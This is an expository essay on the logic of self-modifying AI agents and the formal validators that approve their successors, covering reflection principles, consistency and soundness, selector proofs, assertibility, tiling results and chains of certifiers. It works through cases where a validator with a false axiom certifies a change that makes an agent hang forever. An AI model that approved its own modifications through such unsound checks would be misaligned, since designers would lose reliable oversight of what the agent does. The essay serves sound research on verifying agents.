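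Halbach discusses what he calls the overthinking objection, which is based on such cases. If accepting a consistent theory can commit a person to a contradiction, the thesis seems to rule out accepting some reasonable theories. One could restrict the thesis to sound theories, but Halbach rejects restrictions that people can't check for themselves. He therefore still applies the thesis to PA with ¬Con(PA) but limits what counts as accepting a theory. A person must accept it as able to describe formulas and proofs, and not just as a theory of nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms of PA but has elements besides the ordinary numbers. Halbach allows that a person could perhaps correctly accept PA with ¬Con(PA) as a theory of some such model. The "proof" of a contradiction would then be one of the extra elements, which no one could ever write down.

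Cantini, in *Reflecting and unfolding*, separates what we are committed to in accepting a theory from what we can justifiably accept. Designers who accept a theory with a false axiom are committed to more than they can justifiably accept, and they may not find a contradiction in T+1 that reveals the error. For example, let T be PA plus the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is in fact consistent, this axiom is false, but T+1 and T+2 are still consistent. A validator that reasons in T+1 would prove that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC eventually halts. It could then approve a change that makes the agent wait for the search to finish before answering any more requests, and the agent would wait forever.

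## The case that a system can vouch for itself in a weaker sense

An agent that reasons in T uses a validator because it can't prove reflection for T. Several authors would instead drop the validator and lower the standard to one the agent can meet. The question is then whether meeting that standard is a good enough reason to act.

### Proving consistency one proof at a time

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) replaces the single sentence Con(PA) with an infinite list of sentences: 0 does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code one, and so on. He argues that this list is what David Hilbert meant by consistency, and that PA proves it.

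In Artemov's sense, a proof of an infinite list of sentences has two parts. The first is a program, the selector, that turns any number n into a PA-proof of the nth sentence. The second is a single PA-proof that the selector works for every n. Given the code d of a PA-proof, the selector for consistency produces the following argument.

1. Find a number n that bounds the complexity of every formula in d.
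2. Write down a formula Tr that defines truth for arithmetical formulas up to complexity n. No arithmetical formula does this for all formulas at once, but there is one for each n.
3. Prove in PA that the axioms used in d are true according to Tr and that the rules of proof preserve this, so every line of d is true according to Tr.
4. Prove that 0 = 1 is not true according to Tr, so it isn't a line of d.

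PA proves that this procedure always succeeds. It still doesn't prove Con(PA), because getting from the instances to the general claim requires reflection, as it does with Goodstein's routine. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) lists the halting of Goodstein's sequences among the claims that PA proves in Artemov's way but not in the ordinary way.

Artemov thinks the general sentence Con(PA) is stronger than PA's consistency requires. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) fails only in nonstandard models, where the supposed proof of 0 = 1 is one of the extra elements. In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), he concludes that PA's inability to prove Con(PA) doesn't show that it can't prove its own consistency. But every general claim in arithmetic can fail this way. "The program never deletes its log" can fail in a nonstandard model at a step that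 no real run will reach, and designers still want a proof of the general claim.

Artemov's idea met objections on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics in 2019. He had written there that a scheme is finitarily provable if each instance is. Timothy Chow (2019) replied in *Provability of Consistency* that, by this principle, a proof of Goldbach's conjecture by any means would make the conjecture finitarily provable. The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and if it is true, a short calculation proves each instance. Another post, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, points out that PA proves that it proves all the instances of consistency, whereas the truth of a conjecture like Goldbach's gives no reason to think that PA proves this about the conjecture's instances.

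Unfortunately, that extra proof is easy to get. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) describes a selector that checks whether d codes a T-proof of 0 = 1. If d doesn't, the record of the check is the required proof. If d does, T proves everything, including the sentence that d does not code a proof of 0 = 1. T can prove that this selector always works, whether or not T is consistent.

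Artemov rejects such selectors because they don't come from an informal argument that explains why d can't end in 0 = 1. Grobner formalizes a stricter requirement, that the selector must pick out the axioms d uses and use a T-proof that those axioms are consistent. He shows that ZF and every extension of PA in the language of arithmetic meet this requirement. The requirement is still too weak, because his theorem doesn't assume that the theory is consistent. It covers PA with ¬Con(PA) added, which proves its own inconsistency, and even PA with 0 = 1 added.

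Gadsby's paper contains a result that explains this. Let F be a checkable property of numbers. A weak base theory proves that these two statements are equivalent:

- For every x, T proves F(x).
- If T is consistent, then F(x) holds for every x.

Suppose T proves every F(x). If some F(x) were false, T would also refute it by calculation, so T would be inconsistent. Con(T) therefore implies every F(x). Conversely, suppose Con(T) implies every F(x). T proves each true F(x) by calculation. If any F(x) is false, T is inconsistent and so proves every F(x).

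If F(x) is "x does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1", the second statement becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". If F(x) is about proofs in another theory W, the second statement is Con(T) → Con(W), which is a relative certificate. Gadsby credits this case to Aleksandar Ignjatović. So a selector proof of consistency certifies no more than a relative certificate, which is trivial for T itself.

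An agent could still gain something from selector proofs. Suppose it reasons in PA and may act on a Π1 claim once it has a selector proof of it. By Gadsby's equivalence, it may then act on exactly the Π1 claims that PA + Con(PA) proves, so it does as well as it would with a validator reasoning in that theory. But this rule is reliable only if PA is consistent. The agent also can't approve a successor that follows the same rule, because PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent.

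Artemov claims that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. Given any particular proof, an agent can prove that the proof doesn't end in 0 = 1, but it could also learn this by reading the last line. To approve a successor, the agent needs to reach a conclusion beforehand about all the proofs the successor will ever find.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, starts with an agent that may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. The agent builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the agent's own theory, and the assistant reports that it has found a proof of A. The agent can't infer A from the report, so it has to go through the whole proof itself. Its designers could avoid this by letting it act on "A is provable" whenever it may act on A. That fix doesn't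 help if the agent has proved only that each instance A(n) is provable and needs "for every n, A(n)", or if it has proved "either A is true or A is provable" and can't tell which.

Weaver's solution is a new predicate, "assertible", which is meant to hold of a sentence when there is a perfect justification for asserting it. It obeys these rules:

- If A, then A is assertible.
- "A and B" is assertible exactly when both A and B are, and "A or B" exactly when at least one of them is.
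- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when every A(n) is.
- If some A(n) is assertible, so is "for some n, A(n)".
- If A and A → B are assertible, so is B.

Weaver omits the rule that infers A from "A is assertible", because it would produce a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is assertible, by the rule that infers "A is assertible" from A, and this contradicts L. So L is false. With the omitted rule, the falsity of L would imply that L is not assertible, which is L itself. Weaver also gives up the law "A or not-A" for sentences that contain the assertibility predicate, because that law would make 0 = 1 assertible.

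Let S be PA or an extension of it. Weaver adds to S the rules above, induction for the new vocabulary, and an axiom that all the other axioms are assertible. The resulting theory, S*, proves that every theorem of S* is assertible, by induction on the length of proofs, like the natural argument that all theorems are true. S* also proves that Con(S*) is assertible. Weaver uses the same trivial argument as Grobner to show that each instance of consistency is provable and therefore assertible, and the rule for "every" then extends this to the general statement, Con(S*).

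The agent can use these results because Weaver lets it act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A. An agent that reasons in PA* can therefore install Goodstein's routine without a validator. The agent proves that PA proves each instance of the claim that the routine halts on every input. Each instance is therefore assertible, and so is the full claim.

If S is consistent, S* can't rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible, so it's not obvious that the agent can safely act on what is merely assertible. Weaver observes that any model of S becomes a model of S* if we count every sentence as assertible, including 0 = 1. If S is PA with ¬Con(PA) added, S* even proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and then every sentence is, so the agent may do anything for which it has a licensing condition. But Weaver also proves that if S is sound, S* never proves a false arithmetical sentence to be assertible. So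 anyone who believes that S is sound can let the agent follow the new rule. A validator with RFN(S) would rely on the same belief but hold it as an axiom, whereas Weaver's designers build it into the conditions under which the agent acts.

Weaver finds it much harder to let a second agent act on its own. If the successor acts after proving that a good outcome is assertible, the parent can prove only that it is assertible that a good outcome is assertible. Each generation adds another layer of assertibility. If the first agent may act on proofs with k layers and each successor on proofs with one layer fewer, the line of successors ends after finitely many generations, as it does when each successor reasons at a lower level of reflection.

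To avoid this, Weaver adds constants κ1, κ2, κ3, ..., with axioms stating that each is one more than the next, and lets the nth agent act on κn layers. Ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of these axioms, which keeps the theory consistent, but they can't satisfy all of them at once because they would have to decrease forever. Weaver calls the construction nonstandard, suggests thinking of κ1 as an unspecified very large number, and assumes without proof that his earlier theorems carry over. His simpler alternative is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act.

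### Proving that later proofs will exist

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) uses ordinary provability logic to construct a program that accepts itself as its successor. In his example, a program must say whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. The designer wants every later program in the line to accept the chocolate.

Payor calls a program good if it accepts the chocolate and so does every program that can be reached from it through a finite chain of accepted successors. The obvious design accepts the chocolate and accepts a successor whenever T proves that the successor is good. This program doesn't accept itself. To prove it good, T would have to prove that every program T proves good is good. For a program that refuses the chocolate, this amounts to proving Con(T).

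Now call a program *good if it accepts the chocolate and T proves that every successor it accepts is *good. The definition refers to itself, but only inside "T proves", so the diagonal lemma provides a formula that satisfies it. The new design accepts a successor whenever T proves that the successor is *good. T easily proves that this program is itself *good, because it accepts the chocolate and by design accepts only successors that T proves *good. The program therefore accepts itself, and Payor shows that it also accepts every successor that the old design would have accepted. (A commenter worried that several different formulas might satisfy the definition, so that programs using different ones wouldn't trust each other. He withdrew this after noticing that, by Löb's theorem, they are all provably equivalent.)

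Line 1 of the parent's derivation was that the successor acts only on proofs, and line 2 was that the conclusions of those proofs are true. Payor's change is like letting the parent stop at line 1. He says that we need T to be sound to conclude that a *good program is good.

If each program's answer about the chocolate is easy to check, the old design needed T only to be consistent, not sound. In that case "this program is good" is a Π1 claim, since one chain that ends in a refusal would refute it, and a consistent T can't prove a false Π1 claim. But "this program is *good" is a Π2 claim, because it requires a proof to exist for every accepted successor.

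The difference matters if T is PA with ¬Con(PA) added. This T proves that T is inconsistent, and therefore that T proves every program *good. It follows that T proves *good a program that accepts the chocolate and any successor at all. The new design therefore accepts this program, while the old design, using the same T, would have rejected it. Once accepted, the program can hand over to one that refuses the chocolate.

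Payor regards the change as brittle. The new program rejects a program that accepts a successor after proving only that the successor can be proved *good. He also says the idea isn't new, and links to a proposal of it from 13 years earlier.

### Arithmetic without total multiplication

Dan Willard keeps the single sentence Con(T) and weakens T. In systems he has studied since 1993, subtraction and division are basic operations, and neither gives a result larger than the number it starts from. Such a system can verify that 6 is the product of 2 and 3, but it can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Logicians say that it doesn't prove multiplication total.

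Without multiplication, numbers grow slowly. Adding a number to itself makes it one binary digit longer, while squaring it roughly doubles the number of digits. Gödel's second theorem needs a theory that can reason about proofs of statements about proofs, and the codes for these become very large. Roughly speaking, Willard's systems can't prove that all the codes they would need exist. So he can add an axiom stating that the system, including the axiom itself, has no proof of 0 = 1. His systems stay consistent with this axiom, whereas adding one like it to PA would lead to a contradiction.

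Willard's *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) describes how narrow the exception is. Two of his systems use semantic tableaux, a method that proves a sentence by breaking its negation into parts until every case contains a contradiction. Both become subject to Gödel's theorem again if they treat multiplication as total. A related system also does if it can apply modus ponens, the inference from A and A → B to B, to sentences of about Π2 complexity. However, one system can treat as total an idealized version of floating-point multiplication, the rounded multiplication that computers perform.

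An agent using one of Willard's systems could prove that its own theory is consistent, but only because consistency is an axiom, so the proof gives no reason to believe it to anyone who doubted it. The agent also couldn't approve some ordinary changes, such as adding a routine that multiplies any two whole numbers and returns the exact result. The claim that this routine always returns a result is Π2 and implies that multiplication is total. PA proves this claim easily, but Willard's systems can't prove it.

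### Agents that maximize expected utility

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport describe agents that choose actions by expected utility and don't need a proof before acting. The three build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. One agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify that agent, which can be itself at a later moment.

Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy, a table that assigns an action to every possible observation, in one calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's utility depends only on the resulting behaviour, not on whether the agent modified itself. No self-modifying policy is then strictly better than all the others,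 because some policy produces the same behaviour without self-modification. They find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has already chosen every later action never has to trust a later decision.

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, and this can go wrong. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and knows which try it is on. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red now. Such an agent could have a good reason to modify itself so that it always presses green. To prove that UDT 1.0 has no reason to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to exclude cases like this. Their main theorem makes five assumptions:

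- Limited self-modification: each modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the response it fixes is not itself a modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as an action that looks the same from outside, given that the fixed response was already part of its policy.
- Faith in joint argmax: if the agent knows only that its other response will be part of the best pair of responses, it expects at least as much utility as the best pair would give.
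- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the other response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose whatever maximizes expected utility, though it may not know which action that is.

The proof compares a modification with the best action that leaves the agent unmodified. Fairness implies that the modification is worth as much as a certain pair of responses, and so no more than the best pair. The third assumption implies that the agent can do at least as well by choosing only its present action, provided the other response is part of the best pair. The last two assumptions imply that its later self will choose such a response without being forced to. The modification is therefore no better than the best action that leaves the agent unmodified.

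Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and acknowledge their weak points. They compare the third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also needs an agent that can estimate its own estimates, which requires a theory of probability that can refer to itself without contradiction. They hope to use logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims the agent hasn't yet proved or disproved, but have so far only conjectured that it will give a better theorem.

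An agent can act on these results without waiting for a proof. However, the theorem is about whether the agent wants to change, while a validator has to decide whether a proposed change is acceptable. An agent with mistaken beliefs or a harmful goal can satisfy all five assumptions and not want to modify itself. The theorem also leaves out the usual reason for self-improvement, because in this model working out the best action takes no time or other resources, so an agent gains nothing from faster code.

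## How reliable the validator must be for its approvals to be true

If V is sound, every claim it approves is true. Soundness is a strong requirement, though, and a weaker one is enough to guarantee that many approvals are true. Payor's old design needed only a consistent theory, while his new one needed more. How reliable a validator must be likewise depends on the form of the claims it approves.

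### Claims that something never happens

Suppose V is consistent and proves the Π1 claim "the program never deletes its log". Now suppose the claim is false.

1. The program deletes its log at some particular step, say step 5,000.
2. V can work through the first 5,000 steps by calculation, so V proves that the program deletes its log at step 5,000.
3. V also proves that the program does not delete its log at step 5,000, because this is an instance of the general claim.
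4. V is therefore inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

So every Π1 claim that a consistent V proves is true. The argument requires V to include enough arithmetic for the calculation in line 2, but V's axioms don't all have to be true. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, then PA with ¬Con(PA) added has a false axiom, but every Π1 claim it proves is still true. Designers can't require less than consistency, since an inconsistent V proves every claim.

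A weak base theory can use the same argument to prove that Con(T) is equivalent to reflection for Π1 claims. Reflection implies Con(T) because 0 = 1 is a trivial Π1 claim, and reflection for it is just Con(T). For the converse, suppose that T proves a Π1 claim that has a counterexample. T can verify the counterexample by calculation, so T proves a contradiction, which Con(T) rules out. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* generalizes the argument to show that consistency implies reflection for any class of sentences that T can always refute when they are false.

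A validator that proves Con(T) can approve successors that reason in T when the goal G is a Π1 claim. Fallenstein works this out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* for agents that certify their own successors. The successor performs an action b only after proving "if b, then G". Because G is Π1, this conditional is also Π1 if a calculation can settle whether the successor performs b. Con(T) then implies that every such conditional the successor proves is true.

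### Claims that something eventually happens

The argument fails for Σ1 claims such as "the program eventually halts". If this claim is false, V can prove for each t that the program is still running at step t. All of these facts together contradict the claim, but a proof can use only finitely many of them, which leaves open that the program halts later.

For example, PA with ¬Con(PA) proves, for each n, that n does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1, and it also proves that some number does. Kolmakov (2019), in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability*, recalls that Gödel excluded theories like this from his first incompleteness theorem by assuming the strong condition of ω-consistency. Modern versions often assume only Σ1-soundness, which means that every Σ1 claim the theory proves is true. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes that this is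 equivalent to 1-consistency, and that the standard theories from PA up to ZFC satisfy it. If a Σ1-sound validator proves that a program will halt, the program does halt.

Π2 claims also need Σ1-soundness. Suppose a Σ1-sound V proves that the program answers every request. Then for each request, V proves that the program eventually answers it. Each of these claims is Σ1 and therefore true, so the program does answer every request.

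A validator V that is not Σ1-sound can't be relied on for Π2 claims. Suppose V proves that a certain program halts when in fact it runs forever. If an agent runs that program to completion before answering each request, V proves that the agent answers every request, but the agent never answers any.

So all the Π2 claims V proves are true exactly when all the Σ1 claims it proves are true. *Arithmetical and Hyperarithmetical Worm Battles* (2021) uses a formal version of this equivalence to prove that certain very fast-growing functions always return a value.

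### Partial reflection principles

More complicated claims require a more reliable validator. "After some point, the program never makes another error" is a Σ2 claim, because it has the form "there is a number such that for every later number, something checkable holds". "Every kind of fault eventually stops recurring" adds another "for every" at the front, so it is a Π3 claim.

In *Calibrating Provability Logic*, Beklemishev writes Rn(T) for the principle that every Σn sentence provable in T is true. R0(T) is equivalent to Con(T), and R1(T) states that T is Σ1-sound. Each Rn(T) is a single sentence, because arithmetic can define truth for sentences of any fixed complexity. By the argument about requests, Rn(T) is equivalent to the same principle for Πn+1 sentences, and Kolmakov gives this equivalence for every n. The full scheme RFN(T) is equivalent to all the Rn(T) together.

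The table separates what must be true of V from what V must be able to prove about T.

| Form of claim | Example | Condition on V for its approvals to be true | What V must prove to rely on a successor's T-proofs of such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π1 | The program never deletes its log | V is consistent | Con(T) |
| Σ1 or Π2 | The program answers every request | V is right about Σ1 claims | R1(T) |
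| Σ2 or Π3 | Every kind of fault eventually stops recurring | V is right about Σ2 claims | R2(T) |

Each principle in the last column implies the ones above it, but not the ones below. To see why it does not imply the ones below, let T′ be T with Rn(T) added as an axiom, and suppose T′ is consistent and proves Rn+1(T). The negation of Rn(T) is a Σn+1 sentence, so if T proved it, Rn+1(T) would make it true, contradicting the axiom Rn(T). T′ therefore proves that T does not refute Rn(T), and so proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T′ cannot do this.

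For elementary arithmetic (EA), these principles correspond to induction axioms. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* reports that adding R2(EA) to EA gives exactly the theory with induction for Σ1 formulas, adding R3(EA) gives induction for Σ2 formulas, and so on.

The same paper also describes Rn(T) as a kind of consistency, which holds exactly when adding true Πn sentences to T never produces a contradiction. For n = 1, this means V is right about halting exactly when it doesn't contradict any truth about what programs never do.

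### A stronger validator that certifies a false claim

Suppose the agent reasons in PA. Let U be PA + Con(PA), and let the validator's theory V be U + ¬Con(U). If U is consistent, it doesn't prove Con(U), so V is consistent too. V contains PA and proves Con(PA), so it proves more than PA and has higher consistency strength. When the goal is Π1, the validator can approve successors that reason in PA, while the agent can't. Every Π1 claim the validator approves is true.

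Let p be a program that searches all U-proofs and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Such programs can be fairly small. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) mentions a variant for ZFC written as a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with 7,910 states. The statement that p halts is equivalent to ¬Con(U), which is an axiom of V.

Suppose someone proposes that the agent run p before handling its next request. The agent may install p only if p is certain to return control. V proves that it will, so the gate installs it. But if U is consistent, p runs forever and the agent never handles another request.

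*Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) points out that any consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency makes this kind of mistake. V is such a theory, because a contradiction in U would also be a contradiction in V.

This one mistake leads to many others. For any task that a program could carry out, there is a program that runs p first and then does the task. V certifies that this program will eventually do the task, but the program never starts it. V is still right whenever it proves that the program will never do something.

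The error does not come from the agent's own theory. If PA proves only true claims about which programs halt, it does not prove that p halts, so an agent without a validator would have rejected the routine.

A relative certificate would allow PA with ¬Con(PA) added. This theory is equiconsistent with PA, but it is wrong about halting even if PA is right. V has higher consistency strength than PA and is also wrong about halting. So designers can't tell which of two theories to rely on for halting claims by comparing their consistency strength.

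Designers would probably notice that PA with ¬Con(PA) is a bad validator, since it refutes the consistency of the agent's theory. V passes that test because it proves that PA is consistent. But V also proves that PA proves ¬Con(PA), a false Σ1 claim, so it fails the harder test of not refuting R1(PA). A bad validator can pass this test too. If ZFC is consistent, then ZFC with ¬Con(ZFC) added is also consistent and proves every sentence of RFN(PA), but it also proves the false claim that a search for a contradiction in ZFC will halt. A validator's theorems about the agent's theory determine which successors it can approve, but they don't guarantee that the validator is right about anything beyond Π1 claims.

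### Choosing what to certify

Designers need V only to be consistent if they want a proof that a modified agent never does X, but they also need it to be Σ1-sound if they want a proof that the agent will eventually do Y or will always return control. They can often avoid needing Σ1-soundness by setting a deadline, which makes the claim Π1. The bad validator in the example proves that p halts, but it can't prove that p halts within a trillion steps. It can refute that claim by calculation, so proving it would make the validator inconsistent.

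The deadline can also depend on the request. Let g be a program that calculates a time limit from the request. Then "whenever g returns a limit, the agent answers within it" is a Π1 claim. The designers still have to prove that g always returns a limit, but they can choose a g for which this is easy.

Let IΣn be the theory of arithmetic that allows induction only for Σn formulas. *A Uniform Characterization of Σ₁-Reflection over the Fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (Freund 2015) shows that for every n ≥ 2, the claim that all Σ1 theorems of IΣn are true (Σ1-reflection) is equivalent to the claim that a particular fast-growing function always returns a value. Anyone who accepts that this function always returns a value must therefore accept every halting claim that IΣn proves.

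A validator can be less reliable and still certify Π1 claims correctly, but these claims guarantee less. A program that does nothing satisfies the claims that it never deletes its log, never sends an unauthorized message and never spends money. Designers who want the agent to be useful have to certify that it does something, which requires either a deadline in the claim or a Σ1-sound validator.

In the procrastination paradox, the agent wants a button to be pressed eventually, which is a Σ1 goal with no deadline. A participant in the online discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* had found the paradox puzzling until learning to distinguish consistency from soundness on the natural numbers, but still found it hard to take seriously, because infinite situations seem unlikely and many systems of reasoning fail in them. I think this doubt about claims without deadlines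 is reasonable when the designers know how long a task may take. It is less convincing for an open-ended search, where they may want a guarantee that the search ends but have no useful limit to propose.

All these results also assume that the formal claim describes the real system. V may correctly prove that no instruction in the program ever deletes the log, but a disk failure may still destroy it. Fallenstein's example of a Π1 goal is "do not destroy the world". This goal is Π1 only if, for any given time t, a calculation can settle whether the world survives until t. This holds if, for example, the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation can happen before t. Without such a calculation, the goal may have a more complicated form, and a consistent V could be wrong about it. Even if the goal is Π1, the designers may have chosen a formula that doesn't mean what they think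 it means, and a stronger V won't correct this.

### Settling a dispute about a validator

Designers might disagree about whether to rely on a particular V because they disagree about whether it is consistent. A V-proof of 0 = 1 would show that V is inconsistent. Failing to find one is some evidence that V is consistent, but doesn't prove it.

Disagreements about Σ1-soundness are harder to settle. V is Σ1-sound if every program that V proves will halt does eventually halt, which is a Π2 claim. A critic can point to a program that V proved would halt and that is still running, but a defender can always reply that it hasn't run for long enough. To win, the critic has to prove that the program never halts, using a theory that the defender accepts.

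PA+1 is enough to rule out the bad validator above. It proves Con(PA), and it also proves that if PA proved ¬Con(PA), then ¬Con(PA) would be true. So PA+1 proves that PA does not prove ¬Con(PA), which means that PA + Con(PA) is consistent and p never halts. Anyone who accepts PA+1 must therefore reject this validator's halting claims. People who accept only PA + Con(PA) can't prove that p never halts, because their theory can't prove its own consistency.

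A critic can also check whether V proves ¬Con(V). If it does, V either is inconsistent or proves a false Σ1 claim. The check catches the bad validator but misses others. For example, if ZFC is consistent, PA with the added axiom that ZFC is inconsistent doesn't prove its own inconsistency, but it does prove the false claim that a search for a contradiction in ZFC halts.

*On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (2023) reports a theorem of Craig Smoryński that V is Σ1-sound exactly when adding Con(V) to V yields no new Σ1 theorems. One direction is easy to prove. Suppose V is Σ1-sound, and V with Con(V) added proves a Σ1 claim A. Then V alone proves "A is true or V is inconsistent", which is true because it is also a Σ1 claim. Since V is consistent, A is true, and V can prove it by calculation. The criterion is hard to use as a test, because to show that a Σ1 theorem is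 new, a critic has to prove that V doesn't already prove it.

A defender can try to prove that V is Σ1-sound in a theory that the critic accepts. If V is PA, this is equivalent to proving that a certain game always ends. The game, which Beklemishev calls the Worm, starts with a finite list of numbers and has two rules:

- If the first number is 0, delete it.
- Otherwise, lower the first number by 1, and form a block from it and the unbroken run of numbers right after it that are at least as large as it was before. On move m, replace this block with m + 1 copies of itself.

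A list that starts as the single number 2 becomes 1, 1 after one move and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 after two. It is empty after 51 moves. Beklemishev states that every starting list eventually becomes empty, that PA can't prove this, and that primitive recursive arithmetic proves it equivalent to R1(PA). A critic who doubts PA's halting claims in general must therefore doubt that the game always ends.

A dispute about one approval may be much easier to settle. If V has certified that a program halts, the designers can run the program on a separate machine before installing it. If it halts, that approval was correct, even if V is wrong about other programs.

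## Whether chains of certifiers must end in an unproved assumption

Anyone who doubts a validator's theory V can ask for another theory that proves V consistent, and then ask the same of that theory. Such a chain of certifiers either returns to an earlier theory, goes on forever, or stops at a theory that nothing in the chain certifies. These are the three options in Agrippa's trilemma, an ancient argument that no belief can be fully justified. For theories that include arithmetic, theorems settle much of what each option can achieve.

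### Circles

Suppose two validators reason in S and T, and that S proves Con(T) and T proves Con(S). Then both theories are inconsistent.

1. T can verify the S-proof of Con(T) by calculation, so T proves "S proves Con(T)".
2. T also proves that if S is consistent, every Π1 claim S proves is true. Con(T) is a Π1 claim and T proves Con(S), so T proves Con(T).
3. By Gödel's second theorem, T is inconsistent.
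4. S can verify a T-proof of 0 = 1 by calculation, so S proves ¬Con(T) as well as Con(T), and S is inconsistent too.

This argument doesn't require either theory to contain the other, so giving the two validators very different axioms doesn't help. Stronger certificates don't help either, because they all imply consistency. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, point out that longer circles fail for the same reason. If T0 certifies T1, T1 certifies T2, and so on until the last theory certifies T0, then combining these proofs gives a proof in T0 of its own consistency.

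It follows that in any finite collection of consistent theories, at least one has no certifier in the collection. If they all had one, we could start anywhere and keep moving from a theory to its certifier until we came back to one we had already visited, which would make a circle. This applies to every system of validators that anyone will build, since all of them will be finite.

Certificates of relative consistency can be circular without causing a problem. A weak base theory proves that ZF is consistent if and only if ZFC is, so a validator reasoning in ZF and another reasoning in ZFC can each confirm that the other's theory is consistent if its own is. But this gives no reason to think that either theory is consistent.

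### Endless chains upward

In an infinite collection, every theory can have a certifier. T+1 proves that T is consistent, T+2 proves that T+1 is, and a program can list the whole sequence. But these proofs can't reassure anyone who doubts T, because every later theory contains T's axioms. The union of all these theories is also a theory, and it cannot prove its own consistency.

The chain can continue past the union, and Alan Turing studied such extensions in doctoral work published in 1939. His stages are indexed by ordinals, as the levels of reflection are, but each adds only the statement that the earlier stages are consistent. The difficulty starts at stage ω, the union of the finite stages, because its consistency sentence depends on which program lists its axioms. Two programs that list the same axioms can give versions of stage ω+1 with different theorems.

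Turing showed that for every true Π1 sentence, some version of stage ω+1 proves it. Aaronson's *What Alan T. did for his PhD* explains the trick with programs. Let M be a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so M runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true. Let F be a sound theory with finitely many axioms, and let F0 = F, F1 = F0 + Con(F0), and so on. A second program, P, lists the axioms of a theory F_P as follows.

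1. List the axioms of F.
2. For t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, check whether M halts within t steps. If it doesn't, list Con(F_t). If it does, list Con(F_P).

P refers to the theory that P itself lists. It can do this because Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own code, much as the diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer to itself.

If M never halts, P lists exactly the axioms of stage ω. If M halts, F_P has its own consistency as an axiom, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. F can prove that F_P is inconsistent if M halts, so the next stage, F_P + Con(F_P), proves that M never halts. Therefore, if Goldbach's conjecture is true, one version of stage ω+1 proves it.

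Nobody can learn in this way that the conjecture is true. Someone who accepts all the finite stages has a good reason to believe that stage ω is consistent. That reason supports Con(F_P) only if F_P is stage ω, and it is stage ω only if M never halts. Walsh remarks that the consistency statements contribute nothing to the proof, because the choice of description already encodes the answer. Turing saw this and wrote, "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value". One of Aaronson's readers noticed that P could list 0 = 1 if M halts. Aaronson agreed that this would work, and thinks Turing wanted F to be able to prove that P lists only consistency statements for theories in the sequence.

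If Goldbach's conjecture is false, F_P is inconsistent, and a validator that reasons in F_P + Con(F_P) would approve every change. So designers who know only that a validator reasons at stage ω+1 can't tell what it will approve. They also need to see the program that lists the validator's axioms and know that the program lists the right ones. No consistent version of stage ω+1 proves every true Π1 sentence, because its own consistency is such a sentence and it can't prove that.

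### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing also conjectured that a progression of this kind could reach every arithmetical truth if each stage added local reflection for the earlier ones. According to Pakhomov and colleagues, Feferman refuted this in 1962. The conjecture fails because all of a theory T's local reflection follows from T plus the true Π1 sentences. If T proves A, then T also proves □A → A. If T doesn't prove A, then ¬□A is a true Π1 sentence that implies □A → A. The same holds at every later stage, so the progression proves nothing beyond what PA and the true Π1 sentences prove together, and these don't prove every true Π2 sentence.

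Feferman then showed that the conjecture holds for uniform reflection: for every true sentence of arithmetic, some progression that starts from PA and adds uniform reflection at each stage proves it. His proof is notoriously difficult, and Pakhomov and colleagues give a simpler one. They iterate reflection along any ordering of numbers that a program can compute. The stage at each position consists of PA and uniform reflection for all earlier stages.

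The first step is to construct an ordering L that has no infinite decreasing sequence exactly if φ is true. If φ is false, there is an infinite record of how it fails, which gives an example wherever ¬φ requires one to exist. The finite lists that could begin such a record and don't yet contain a mistake form a tree, in which each list branches into its possible continuations. If φ is true, every attempt to write the record eventually contains a mistake, so the tree has no infinite path. L puts the lists in a linear order in which each list comes after all its continuations. An infinite path through the tree therefore gives an infinite decreasing sequence in L, and the converse also holds.

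The second step uses ACA0, a theory about numbers and sets of numbers that proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. ACA0 proves that φ holds if L has no infinite decreasing sequence, so PA with induction along L for every arithmetical formula proves φ. The third step uses Löb's theorem to show that the theory obtained by iterating uniform reflection along L, and then once more, proves all of this induction and therefore φ.

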